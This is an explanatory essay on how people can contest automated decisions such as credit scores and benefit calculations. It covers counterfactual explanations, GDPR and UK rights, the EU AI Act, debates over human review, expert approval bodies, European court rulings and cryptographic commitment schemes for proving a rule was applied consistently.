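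Both statements are true, and a real model with dozens of features would allow many more. Whoever designs the search chooses which one she gets. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) argues that this gives the firm considerable power over her. It adds that the features in a file don't correspond neatly to things people can do. Someone who changes jobs to earn more also has less time with her current employer, which may lower her score. The lender may also have replaced the model before she applies again.

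A worse problem for a person contesting a decision is that an explanation can be true without revealing the error. The mother of three would spot the mistake at once if her explanation mentioned that a third child would raise her award from £145 to £195. But earning £91 a week less would have almost exactly the same effect, and an explanation that mentioned only her earnings would never lead her to the error. The search looks for a small change and cannot identify which entry is false, so a plain copy of her file would help her more.

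The method also takes the model's rule as given, so it produces a valid counterfactual even when the earnings limit is wrong. But it can expose some bad rules. When Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tried it on a model that predicted law students' grades, the changes it listed for some Black students included being white.

### The rights in late 2026

How much of this a refused person can demand depends on where she lives and how far the organisation has automated the decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, she has a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles her at least to obtain human intervention, put her point of view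 and contest the decision. The text does not require the person who intervenes to decide the case afresh, as a merits tribunal would.

An organisation could try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court's 2025 judgment on another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, concerned the separate right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

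In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the article's present form as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working note from April, the member states' compromise text kept the prohibition but clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This clarification would let firms automate more decisions without changing what a refused customer can do afterwards.

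None of this is law yet, so the original Article 22 still applies. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but that talks cannot start until the European Parliament has one. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament's position in February.

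Britain has gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D from February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone on most lawful grounds, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties apply unless a human had meaningful involvement in the decision, so having someone approve it without real review should not be enough to avoid them.

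Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not, because it applies even if an official made the final choice. A person can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if the system is high-risk and the decision significantly and adversely affected her. High-risk fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, and it depends on the supplier's instructions for the information it needs, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. Article 86 grants only an explanation, so she would still need an appeal or a court to change the decision.

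That right may already apply. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. An amendment in July postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. That suggests the right has existed since August. But the test for whether a system is high-risk is in Section 1, so a firm could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk until December 2027. The supplier's duty to provide instructions is in Section 2, so even a firm willing to answer might find that its supplier is not yet obliged to help.

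American law has no general equivalent, though Huq sees courts moving tentatively in that direction. In 2016, for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

### Whether human review makes decisions worse

Huq's main objection is that human review may add more errors than it removes. In the Psyche essay he relies on the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. Huq thinks the finding still stands, and that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. His article gives an example from Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city abandoned a very effective model for finding defective water pipes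 and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer.

How much this matters for appeals depends on what share of appellants had wrong decisions. Suppose a reviewer corrects 75 per cent of the wrong decisions he sees and wrongly overturns 20 per cent of the right ones. If 50 of 100 appellants had wrong decisions, he corrects 37 or 38 of them and wrongly overturns 10 right ones. If only 20 did, he corrects 15 and wrongly overturns 16, which leaves one more error than before. In general, if he corrects a share s of the wrong decisions and overturns a share e of the right ones, he reduces errors only when the proportion of appellants with wrong decisions is above e/(s + e), which is about 21 per cent in this example.

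This is why Huq worries about well-off parents. If they appeal low grades their children deserved, they bring that proportion down, and the reviewer may do more harm than good. Meanwhile, students whose families can't manage an appeal keep grades that are too low.

But one of Huq's own examples suggests that reviewing individual decisions can help. Between 2013 and 2015 MiDAS, Michigan's system for handling unemployment claims, tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85 per cent of those accusations were false. Where staff worked with the system, the figure was about 44 per cent. Huq calls that not much better than flipping a coin, which is fair criticism of the agency, but it is about half the software's rate. The two sets of claims may have differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, when 85 per cent of accusations are false, even a reviewer who decided by flipping a coin would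 help. Out of 100 accused people, the reviewer would on average clear 42 or 43 who were innocent and 7 or 8 who were guilty.

Meehl also allowed an exception to his own finding. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Appellants often bring facts of this kind, such as a third birth certificate. However, reviewers may start to find exceptions too often. A tribunal that recalculates a benefit has little room to do this because the regulations allow only one answer, but a reviewer who second-guesses a predicted risk of default has plenty. Huq's objection is therefore strongest for predictions, which outcome review handles badly anyway.

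Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the people it gives a 30 per cent risk of default do default. He would also ask whether the errors fall mainly on vulnerable groups, and in the essay he prefers to enforce the right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman rather than lawsuits. That could improve the odds for everyone, but it offers little to the claimant among the unlucky 3 per cent, who could still have no money even if the system is very well calibrated.

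Huq considers people's interests in taking part and in getting reasons, and concludes that they don't justify a general right to a human decision. Waldron's argument doesn't seem to need that right, because it requires somebody to listen, which could happen after the software has produced its result. Huq himself thinks the real dispute is about when humans become involved rather than whether they do.

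Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, has a related doubt about the people these laws rely on. He surveyed 41 policies, 20 of which restrict decisions that software makes alone, and concluded from the research that people cannot reliably provide the oversight such policies expect. In a 2019 experiment he ran with Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk tool's predictions about criminal defendants still predicted less accurately than the tool alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the tool's. Green fears that such oversight makes matters worse by reassuring agencies about bad systems and shifting blame to the junior staff who approve the results.

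Green, however, uses "oversight" to mean human judgment when the algorithm gives its result, such as when a judge is looking at a risk score. A tribunal hearing an appeal months later has a different job and has evidence the software never had. New evidence can help even at the earlier stage, as payroll records did in HMRC's pilot.

This reply holds only for reviewers who actually start again. Many firms would probably count an employee with five minutes, the score on the screen and no new documents as human intervention under Article 22(3), and she would have all the weaknesses Green describes. He wants agencies to justify each system in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to win public approval for it. That proposal is compatible with appeals, but an agency that relies on them to catch its errors would have to find out whether they do.

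## The case for dividing the work among decision-makers, courts and expert bodies

Green's proposal is close to the third position, in which experts examine the system on everyone's behalf and someone who has been refused then argues only about her own case.

The main attraction of dividing the work is lower cost. If an expert report on a benefits system costs £50,000 and 200 claimants each commission one, they spend £10 million on the same question, though most of them are disputing far less than £50,000. They may also get different answers, because one tribunal can accept an expert's view of the code while another rejects it. The Law Commission of England and Wales, an official body that recommends changes to the law, raised a related concern in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025), calling judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions.

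It is less clear who should examine the system and how much a person should still be able to dispute after that examination. Four designs differ considerably on both points.

| Design | Who examines the system, and when | What the person can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm commission | A public body of experts, before use and again after a set time | Her own decision, through a fuller assessment or a test case |
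| Reviewability | A court, auditor or regulator, after a problem arises, using records kept from the start | Whatever the records allow a reviewer to reconstruct |
| The Dutch AERIUS ruling | Anyone affected, once the authority has published how the software works | The software's assumptions as well as the result |
| Approved measuring devices | A technical institute, before use | The result, if she can give a concrete reason to doubt it |

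### An algorithm commission

Lord Sales described his algorithm commission in a lecture, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2019). He thought government departments should assess the impact of software before using it, just as they already assess effects on equality and the environment. But a department that has bought its software from a contractor may have nobody able to judge it, and Parliament is unlikely to have the expertise either.

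The commission would employ coding technicians, assisted by lawyers and ethicists. It could see commercially sensitive code if it kept it confidential. It would also take evidence from outside groups and publish as much as possible. Sales wanted a second review after a set period because some effects appear only in use. He expected private systems to be harder to cover, because firms all over the world introduce them and the commission would first have to find the important ones. For these systems, it might have to rely more on checks after deployment. He warned that all of this would be expensive.

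The commission would also help the courts. A claimant who challenges a system has to obtain its code, and if the code is a trade secret, the judge may let only a small group of people see it. Each side then calls an expert, whom the other side cross-examines. Sales thought this process would be slow, expensive and out of place in judicial review. He suggested a court could instead send the code to the commission, or to an independent expert, for a neutral report. The commission could also ask the courts for guidance on human rights.

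Sales accepted that judicial review of every automated decision was impossible, and suggested two alternatives. A dissatisfied person could ask for a more detailed assessment, a sort of "advanced search option" with a much longer form. Courts could look for cases that raise a problem with the system and hear them together, or pick one as a pilot. The longer form would help someone whose circumstances the short one had missed, but it would do little about a wrong rule if the second assessment applied the same rule.

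One objection is that one group of experts would be checking another. Sales conceded that "to some degree there is no escape from this", because the commission exists to do what the public cannot. He would reduce the danger by making its procedures and reports as open as possible. That would only partly help, since outsiders could read the commission's reasoning but not the confidential code it had examined. A claimant who thought the report was wrong would need her own expert with the same access, which would bring back much of the cost. Still, most claimants now have no expert, so even a report they can't fully check could be an improvement.

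Britain has not set up such a body. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some of the harms but no single body coordinates them. It expected the gaps to leave some people without redress.

### Records for a later reviewer

Cobbe and colleagues put less weight on advance approval. They want organisations to keep records at every stage so that others can later reconstruct what happened. They call this reviewability, an idea they borrow from judicial review.

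The records would start at commissioning, with the impact assessment and the terms of purchase. Developers would record where the training data came from, how they cleaned it and how the model performed in tests. Once the system was in use, it would log each person's inputs and result, and staff would note what they did with the result. Auditors would later add their findings. Cobbe and colleagues would give each reviewer only the records relevant to the reviewer's question, in a form the reviewer can understand, so a claimant might get the log of her own case while a court got the test results too.

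Without a record of versions, a reviewer can easily test the wrong system. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant on 3 March and updates its model on 10 March. In April a reviewer runs her file again and the new model accepts her. The reviewer cannot tell whether the old model was faulty or the lender had relaxed its threshold. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (*Contestable Black Boxes*, 2020) therefore want organisations to keep the version that made the decision, together with its inputs and the relevant facts about the world at the time.

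They illustrate this with air fares. After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt, Lufthansa's pricing software raised fares by up to 30 per cent. Lufthansa at first replied that the algorithm had acted autonomously, but Germany's competition authority said that made no difference. The authority cleared the airline because the cheaper groups of seats had sold out and the price range for each group was comparable with previous years. To check that the cheaper groups had sold out, a later reviewer would need a record of when each one did, which no passenger has.

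Aler Tubella and colleagues would turn such findings into a "compliance contract", a list of rules precise enough for a program to check. Lawyers and developers would write it, ideally with the regulator's approval. When someone contested a decision, the program would check whether the system had followed the rules in that case. If it had, and the regulator had accepted the rules, the organisation could dismiss a complaint that the decision was unlawful. Checking every decision this way could be slow and expensive, so they suggest that checking only the contested ones may be better.

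One sample rule lets the price of a group of seats differ by up to 30 per cent from its average over the previous five years, for the same route and day. The rule is only a simple illustration, but it has a flaw that no check on a single fare would find. If the seats have cost €100 for five years, the airline can charge €130 in the next. The five-year average is then €106, which allows almost €138 the year after. If the airline keeps charging the maximum, the limit reaches about €176 by the fifth year. Every fare complies with the rule, so every passenger who challenges a fare loses, and somebody therefore has to be able to reopen the rule itself.

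Reviewability avoids that problem because nobody has to treat the rule as settled. Its weakness is that the organisation under review writes the records, and it may leave things out or never look at what it keeps. Aler Tubella and colleagues add that very thorough record-keeping can conflict with data protection. Where the records are incomplete, they suggest rerunning the decision under the monitoring program, which could still find some violations.

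### Publishing the assumptions

The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, took another approach in a 2017 case about AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or building project will deposit on protected nature reserves. Under the national nitrogen programme, a project that added no more than 0.05 moles per hectare a year needed no permission. A project that added more than 1 mole needed a permit, and for amounts in between, the developer usually only had to notify the authorities. A small change in the program's assumptions could therefore affect whether a farmer needed a permit.

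An environmental group challenged permits for livestock farms, including the software calculations behind them. The court saw that the software could be a black box to the people affected, which would put them at a disadvantage against the authorities in court. On 17 May 2017 it ordered the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. Objectors could then dispute those assumptions, and a judge could review them. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied much the same reasoning to a homeowner's dispute over an automated property valuation.

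This divides the work differently from Sales's commission. The authority explains the system once, but nobody's approval is final, so any objector can challenge a bad assumption. That suits an environmental group that can hire a specialist in air pollution, but a homeowner may find several hundred pages of modelling assumptions no more useful than a black box. If the system uses a learned model, the published choices and data may also not show how the model weighed any one person's file.

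Technical review can also miss legal faults in how a system's results are used. In 2019 the Council of State ruled that the nitrogen programme could not be a basis for permits, because it relied on future conservation benefits that were still uncertain. An expert could have confirmed that AERIUS calculated every deposit correctly and still have missed this fault, because it was in the legal scheme that used the figures.

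### Devices that courts presume to be right

German courts go furthest in relying on an earlier technical examination. Before the police can use a new type of speed camera, the national measurement institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, examines the design. Calibration offices then check each camera regularly, and the police have to follow the operating manual. Since a 1993 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, a judge who convicts a driver on a camera reading normally has to state only the measurement method and the deduction for error. The usual deduction is 3 km/h at speeds up to 100 km/h and 3 per cent above that.

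A driver can still contest the reading, but he has to give a concrete reason for doubt, such as a camera at the wrong angle or a second car in the measuring area. Saying that cameras sometimes make mistakes is not enough, because the approval and the margin already account for that.

The police usually hold the evidence a driver would need to challenge a reading. In one case, the authority refused a driver's request for the raw measurement data, which were not in the court file. The lower courts saw no concrete reason to doubt the reading, but the driver could hardly have found one without the data. On 12 November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the refusal had violated his right to a fair trial. A driver must ask in good time, and only for existing material that is connected with the alleged offence and relevant to his defence. The court left the presumption in place, so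 the reading stands if the driver finds nothing wrong with it.

This division is sensible for speed cameras because the driver gets what he needs to check his own measurement without having to repeat the PTB's work. But the right does little for him if the camera deletes the data. In 2019 the constitutional court of Saarland, one of the German states, overturned a driver's conviction because the camera had not stored its raw data. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a similar complaint as inadmissible in 2023. Drivers can therefore see the data that the police have, but they have no established federal right to make the police keep it.

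Copying the presumption for benefits or loans would be risky. The PTB can compare a camera's reading with a reference measurement of the same car's speed, but nobody can make that comparison for an applicant's risk of default, particularly if the lender has refused her the loan. The German courts also rely on the method giving the same result under the same conditions, and a model that its owner retrains every month may not do that.

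### What an approval can miss

An approval covers only the system that the experts reviewed. An expert body that had approved HMRC's Child Benefit pilot would have approved a 12-month search and an early payroll check, but the rollout searched a longer period and had no early payroll check. Since the longer search was an accident, a duty to report planned changes would not have covered it.

A better safeguard would be to rerun a fixed set of test cases after every update and compare the results person by person, because totals can hide changes. If an update newly flags 30 people out of 1,000 and clears 30 others, the number flagged stays the same although 60 decisions have changed. A commission could require such a test, but it would also have to decide how many changed results should trigger a new examination.

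Even a current approval can miss faults, because testers check only a limited number of cases. A system that gets 1 per cent of decisions wrong has about one chance in twenty of passing a random test of 300 cases without an error. If it then decides a million cases, it will get about 10,000 of them wrong.

Faults that affect a small group are even harder for an auditor to detect. A random sample of 100 of HMRC's 23,794 enquiries would have included, on average, only three or four from Northern Ireland, too few to show that the system was wrong about nine in ten claimants there. However, a Belfast family that had flown out and come home through the Republic knew immediately what had happened.

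A presumption of reliability can stop that family from being heard. The German rule came close to doing this before 2020, and English courts made a similar presumption about computers when they convicted branch managers on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. Even if the experts are right 999 times in 1,000, the danger remains, because judges will get used to rejecting complaints and the one good complaint will look like all the others.

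Individual challenges can also reveal experts' mistakes. The PTB had approved a speed camera called the Leivtec XV3, but private specialists who examined readings in drivers' cases found that it could give wrong readings in certain situations. In March 2021 the manufacturer asked the police to stop using it, and the PTB then confirmed errors beyond the permitted limits. The fault was discovered because drivers could still contest readings and some could pay a specialist.

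The law firm Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* describes *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), a New Zealand case about an automated report of one man's convictions. He complained that the report was wrong and that others had relied on it in later court proceedings and when he applied for jobs. The Ministry of Justice accepted that its software had mixed up conviction and sentencing dates and so misstated the number of his convictions. Police and judges use the underlying case management system every day, including for sentencing, but the man himself was the person most likely to notice the error.

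The High Court had called producing the report "essentially mechanical" and outside judicial review. The Court of Appeal disagreed with that reasoning, because the system operates as part of the government's executive powers. It did not finally decide the point, since the appeal failed because the Ministry had already corrected the error. New Zealand's privacy law separately lets people seek correction of inaccurate personal information through the Privacy Commissioner and a tribunal, which could have been enough to fix the appellant's own record.

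These cases count against treating an approval as final. An approval could still settle routine questions, such as whether the program adds up correctly, but give way when someone produces evidence from her own case. She also needs somewhere to send that evidence. If a tribunal corrects her award and nobody tells the expert body, the approval will stay in force and the fault will remain. A stronger alternative would shift the burden of proof to the organisation once she has raised a plausible doubt.

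### Two law commissions at work

The Law Commission of England and Wales announced its project on automated decision-making by public bodies in September 2025. It called the need for a coherent legal framework arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". The Commission will first identify the important systems in government and the legal barriers they face, then look for general solutions and work with particular departments on their systems. It might recommend a single legal framework, separate reforms for individual departments, or a guide to best practice. A guide would probably give a person who is refused no new rights to enforce.

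The project appears to be at an early stage. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) does not list it in its table of public law projects for the year to March 2026, although staff spoke about the subject at several events. The Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026), published in June, lists it as one of 20 projects under way in April.

One question for the project is what to do about officials who follow an automated recommendation. Samiul Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the new British rights to contest a decision do not apply if a human had meaningful involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result. (He is not the Aziz Huq who proposed well-calibrated machine decisions.) An older rule of English public law, the *Tameside* duty, requires officials to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before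 deciding. Expert approval of the software could weaken that duty in practice, because an official might treat it as a reason to trust the software and ask nothing further about the person concerned.

Another Law Commission project might do more to connect individual cases with the system, but it is on hold until the Commission has the resources and has agreed the terms of reference. It would study the internal reconsiderations that people often have to request before they can appeal. These settle far more benefit and immigration claims than courts and tribunals do, yet in some areas a high proportion of later appeals succeed. The Commission wants departments to learn from those results and make fewer wrong decisions in the first place.

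New Zealand's justice minister asked for a review of the government's use of automated decisions in April 2026. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) gave the lack of a clear framework as the reason. Agencies were handling legal risk separately, which could lead to poor practice in some places and needless caution in others. The terms of reference cover software that makes the final decision and software that only scores, sorts or recommends. The Commission will consider whether agencies need specific authority from Parliament to automate decisions, and whether the law should add safeguards against risks such as bias, error and decisions that are hard to review.

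The New Zealand Law Commission, unlike its English counterpart, will not advise on whether particular systems are lawful. It plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. Both projects deal only with public bodies, so neither will settle what applicants refused by a lender or employer are entitled to dispute.

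## Whether one explanation can be checked without the rest of the system

When a private firm refuses someone, she often has only the firm's explanation of why. She can check part of it herself. If the explanation gives her income as £18,000 and she earns £28,000, a payslip will prove that figure wrong. Checking whether the firm used the rule it describes is much harder, because her one result may fit several rules. In the leading European case on such explanations, an expert concluded that a woman could verify hers only with the help of other people's scores.

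### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month contract with a woman the courts call CK, saying her credit was not good enough. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) describes the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, as Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The agency went to court, arguing that it had to protect a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had broken the law, because it had neither given her enough information nor properly explained why it couldn't. The agency had said that its method gave certain social and demographic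 data "equal weighting".

The judgment was final, but the agency sent CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, and the city refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough. The administrative court in Vienna, Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), considered that the city had no power to reconsider an enforceable judgment. By then CK had won before both the authority and a court, but she still didn't know how the agency had scored her.

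The little information CK had made the refusal harder to understand. The agency told her she had very good credit, yet the operator had concluded from the agency's assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court thought it highly likely that the information she received was false. The discrepancy may have had a more innocent explanation, such as a second score based on different data, but CK had no way to tell. She had grounds for suspicion only because she could compare the rating with the refusal. If the agency had told her that her credit was poor, its account could have been just as inaccurate without anyone noticing.

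### What the expert wanted

The Vienna court had to issue the enforcement order that the city should have issued. Under Austrian law such an order must say exactly what the agency has to do, and the agency would be fined daily until it complied. A duty to provide "meaningful information" was too vague for that, so the court appointed a university professor to work out what the agency should disclose.

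Under the professor's list, the agency would have to disclose the data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex. It would also have to disclose the value it gave her for each factor, the formula that turned those values into a score, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. Suppose people aged 25 to 34 get 4 points for age and people aged 35 to 49 get 7. A woman of 34 would learn that she got 4 points and would have got 7 at 35.

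With all this, CK could have redone the calculation, but getting the same score would prove less than it seems to, because many formulas can produce it. Even with just two factors, many formulas would give a score of 12 to a woman who has 3 points for the first and 2 for the second.

| Possible formula | Her score (3 and 2 points) | Another customer's score (1 and 4 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × first factor + 3 × second factor | 12 | 14 |
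| 4 × first factor | 12 | 4 |
| 6 × second factor | 12 | 24 |

All three formulas fit her score exactly, although two of them ignore one of the factors. The other customer's score would rule out at least two of the three. Each factor in such a formula has an unknown weight, and each customer's score gives one equation, so working out ten weights takes at least ten customers with sufficiently different points, and an eleventh to test the result.

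The professor also wanted comparison cases. The agency would have to list all the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, extending the period if there were fewer than 100. It would then have to document each case as fully as CK's, or give the list to the court, which could narrow it to as few as 25 cases. The agency would also have to explain every score that differed from what the formula predicted. If the documents raised doubts about the formula, an expert would get access to the agency's computer systems, so a dispute over one phone contract could have ended in something close to a system audit.

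Even a random sample of 25 cases would probably expose a formula that was badly wrong. If the formula gave the wrong score for one customer in ten, the sample would include at least one mismatch about 93 per cent of the time. If it was wrong for one in a hundred, the chance would be about 22 per cent with 25 cases and about 63 per cent with 100. A court could improve those odds by choosing the cases deliberately, for instance customers who resembled CK in every respect but one.

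The customers in the comparison cases have privacy rights too. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General who advised the CJEU on the case, noted that the expert wanted these cases without anonymisation. Removing the names might not have helped much, since a date of birth, sex and address are enough to identify most people. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the agency could show such files, and its trade secrets, only to a court or an authority, which would do the checking itself. The Vienna court recognised that CK might then lack the details she needed to contest the decision.

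### The Court's answer

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and an agency can't avoid giving one because its system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The formula and value tables on the expert's list may be what a person needs to check a score, but most people couldn't follow them, and the Court was more concerned with whether CK could understand the decision.

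The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how much her result would have changed with different data. That is in effect a counterfactual explanation, like the lender's statement that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

The Vienna court had also asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can find out whether it is true. The CJEU answered that question together with two broader ones and never said that the person must be able to do so. The agency must describe what it actually did, so a false explanation is unlawful, but CK might need somebody else to discover that it was false.

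Her contradictory results were easier to deal with. If the agency had never sent her the profile it gave the operator, she could demand a copy. If that profile did differ from the rating the agency had told her about, the agency would have to explain why.

An agency that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must now give that material to the authority or court, which decides in each case how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law did not allow an Austrian rule that generally refused access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. Supporters of dividing the work should like this arrangement, because the person receives an account she can follow and a public body receives the material it would need to test that account. But the Court asked the public body only to weigh the competing interests. It did not expressly tell anyone to recalculate a score, and a judge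 with 25 comparison files would probably need the professor's help again to do so.

### Later rulings in Austria and Germany

It is unclear whether the Vienna court has since decided what CK should receive. Other Austrian bodies began applying the judgment almost at once. On 11 March 2025 the data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned the credit agencies' trade association in writing that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, because the explanation has to address the particular person's case. The authority added that it could fine agencies for breaches.

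PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a May 2025 decision in which the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another person's complaint. The agency was probably the same one, since the company in each case went through a merger on 29 September 2021. It had denied making automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant. During the proceedings, it emerged that the agency had given companies scores for this person in 2016 and 2018, which indicated very good credit. The agency also cited trade secrets but didn't specify them or hand them over, despite the court's repeated requests.

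The court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation, almost six and a half years after the December 2018 complaint. A court can't test an explanation through confidential review if the agency withholds the material from the court too.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled in June 2026 that the mere possibility of an automated decision does not entitle a person to an explanation. A mail-order firm had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The firm's software could refuse customers with poor scores the option of paying by invoice or in instalments, and a lower court thought this was enough to entitle him to an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed because the lower court had not established that anyone had made an automated decision about him.

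This is reasonable if explanations are meant to help people contest decisions, since the man may have had nothing to contest. But it could make comparison cases harder to collect. A consumer group might ask 50 volunteers to request explanations so that it can compare the answers. Any volunteer who couldn't point to a decision that significantly affected them would have no right to learn the logic behind the score, and some of the most useful volunteers would be people the firm had accepted.

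Germany's Federal Court of Justice has made it easier to prove that a score mattered to a refusal. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), it is enough that the refusal came soon after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the score. The claimant in that case had a table of all the scores SCHUFA had given its customers over 12 months. For enquiries from one bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain why.

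He could at least compare his own results. A full explanation of the 2.13 per cent result would also have to account for the 22.43 per cent one, perhaps by pointing to a new debt or a different scoring model. This comparison doesn't put anyone else's privacy at risk, but many people who are refused have only one result.

### One explanation, two rules

A person can receive a true, clear and specific explanation of her result and still not know which rule the firm applied. Suppose a lender uses one of two rules. Rule A requires a monthly income of 2,000 from everyone. Rule B requires 2,000 in district 1 but only 1,500 in district 2. Under either rule, the lender would refuse a woman in district 1 who earns 1,800 and tell her that another 200 would have been enough.

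| Applicant | Under rule A | Under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| District 1, income 1,800 | Refused, 200 short | Refused, 200 short |
| District 2, income 1,800 | Refused, 200 short | Accepted |
| District 2, income 1,400 | Refused, 600 short | Refused, 100 short |
| District 2, income 2,500 | Accepted | Accepted |

Her explanation is correct under both rules. Comparing letters with her neighbours in district 1 would not show which rule the lender used, because both rules give each applicant there the same result and the same shortfall. A letter to an applicant in district 2 who earns 1,800 would show it, since rule A refuses him and rule B accepts him. Both rules refuse an applicant there who earns 1,400, but the size of his shortfall would show which one applied. A letter to an applicant there who earns 2,500 would not help identify the rule.

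Whether the woman needs to know which rule the lender used depends on what she is disputing. If she says the lender misread her payslip, both rules give the same result and district 2 doesn't matter. If most people in district 1 belong to an ethnic minority, the difference between the rules could decide whether she has a discrimination claim. If the decision were about a benefit, she could check it against the regulations instead, but a lender's criteria are usually not set out in regulations.

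Under rule B, the explanation also omits that the lender would have accepted her on the same income in district 2. A program that looks for the smallest change to her file may report only the extra 200. She could find out if the lender let her ask what would have happened in district 2. The answer would distinguish the rules as well as a real applicant's result would, without exposing anyone's data.

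So she needs the system's result for a different file, which doesn't have to belong to a real person. For a rule this simple, a few questions are enough. Each income she asks about halves the range where the threshold could lie, so seven questions locate it to within 10 in a range of 1,000. Doing this for twenty districts would take 140 questions. But a model with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible files, too many to ask about them all.

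With made-up files, unlike real cases, the lender might use a newer version of the model or a test copy with different settings. The answers would then reveal nothing about the rule that refused the applicant. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) proved that a single explanation from a system people can only query remotely cannot guarantee that a decision was free of discrimination. Le Merrer and Trédan, who wrote the paper, thought cryptography might help, and other researchers had already proposed a cryptographic approach.

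### Committing to a rule in advance

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes a way for an organisation to prove that it fixed its rule beforehand and applied it to everyone, without publishing its source code. The method combines a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

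A lender would begin by writing its rule as a program, R, with all the thresholds included. It would then pick a long random number, r, and put both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters:

c = H(R, r)

The lender publishes the string c before it takes any applications. Nobody can work back from c to the rule, and the random number stops people from guessing likely rules and checking them against c. The lender has no practical way to find a different rule that gives the same string, so it can't later pass off another rule as the original. Everyone has to see the same string, or it would not show that everyone faced the same rule.

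When an applicant sends in her file, x, the lender runs its rule and gets a result, y. The lender sends its refusal with a proof that it knows a rule R and a value r for which H(R, r) = c and R(x) = y. Her software, or a consumer group's, checks the proof using only c, x and y, which she already has. If the check succeeds, she knows that the rule the lender committed to in c produced this result from her file, although she has never seen the rule.

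This can be proved without opening the envelope. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind man. His friend wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which is which. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and his friend says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

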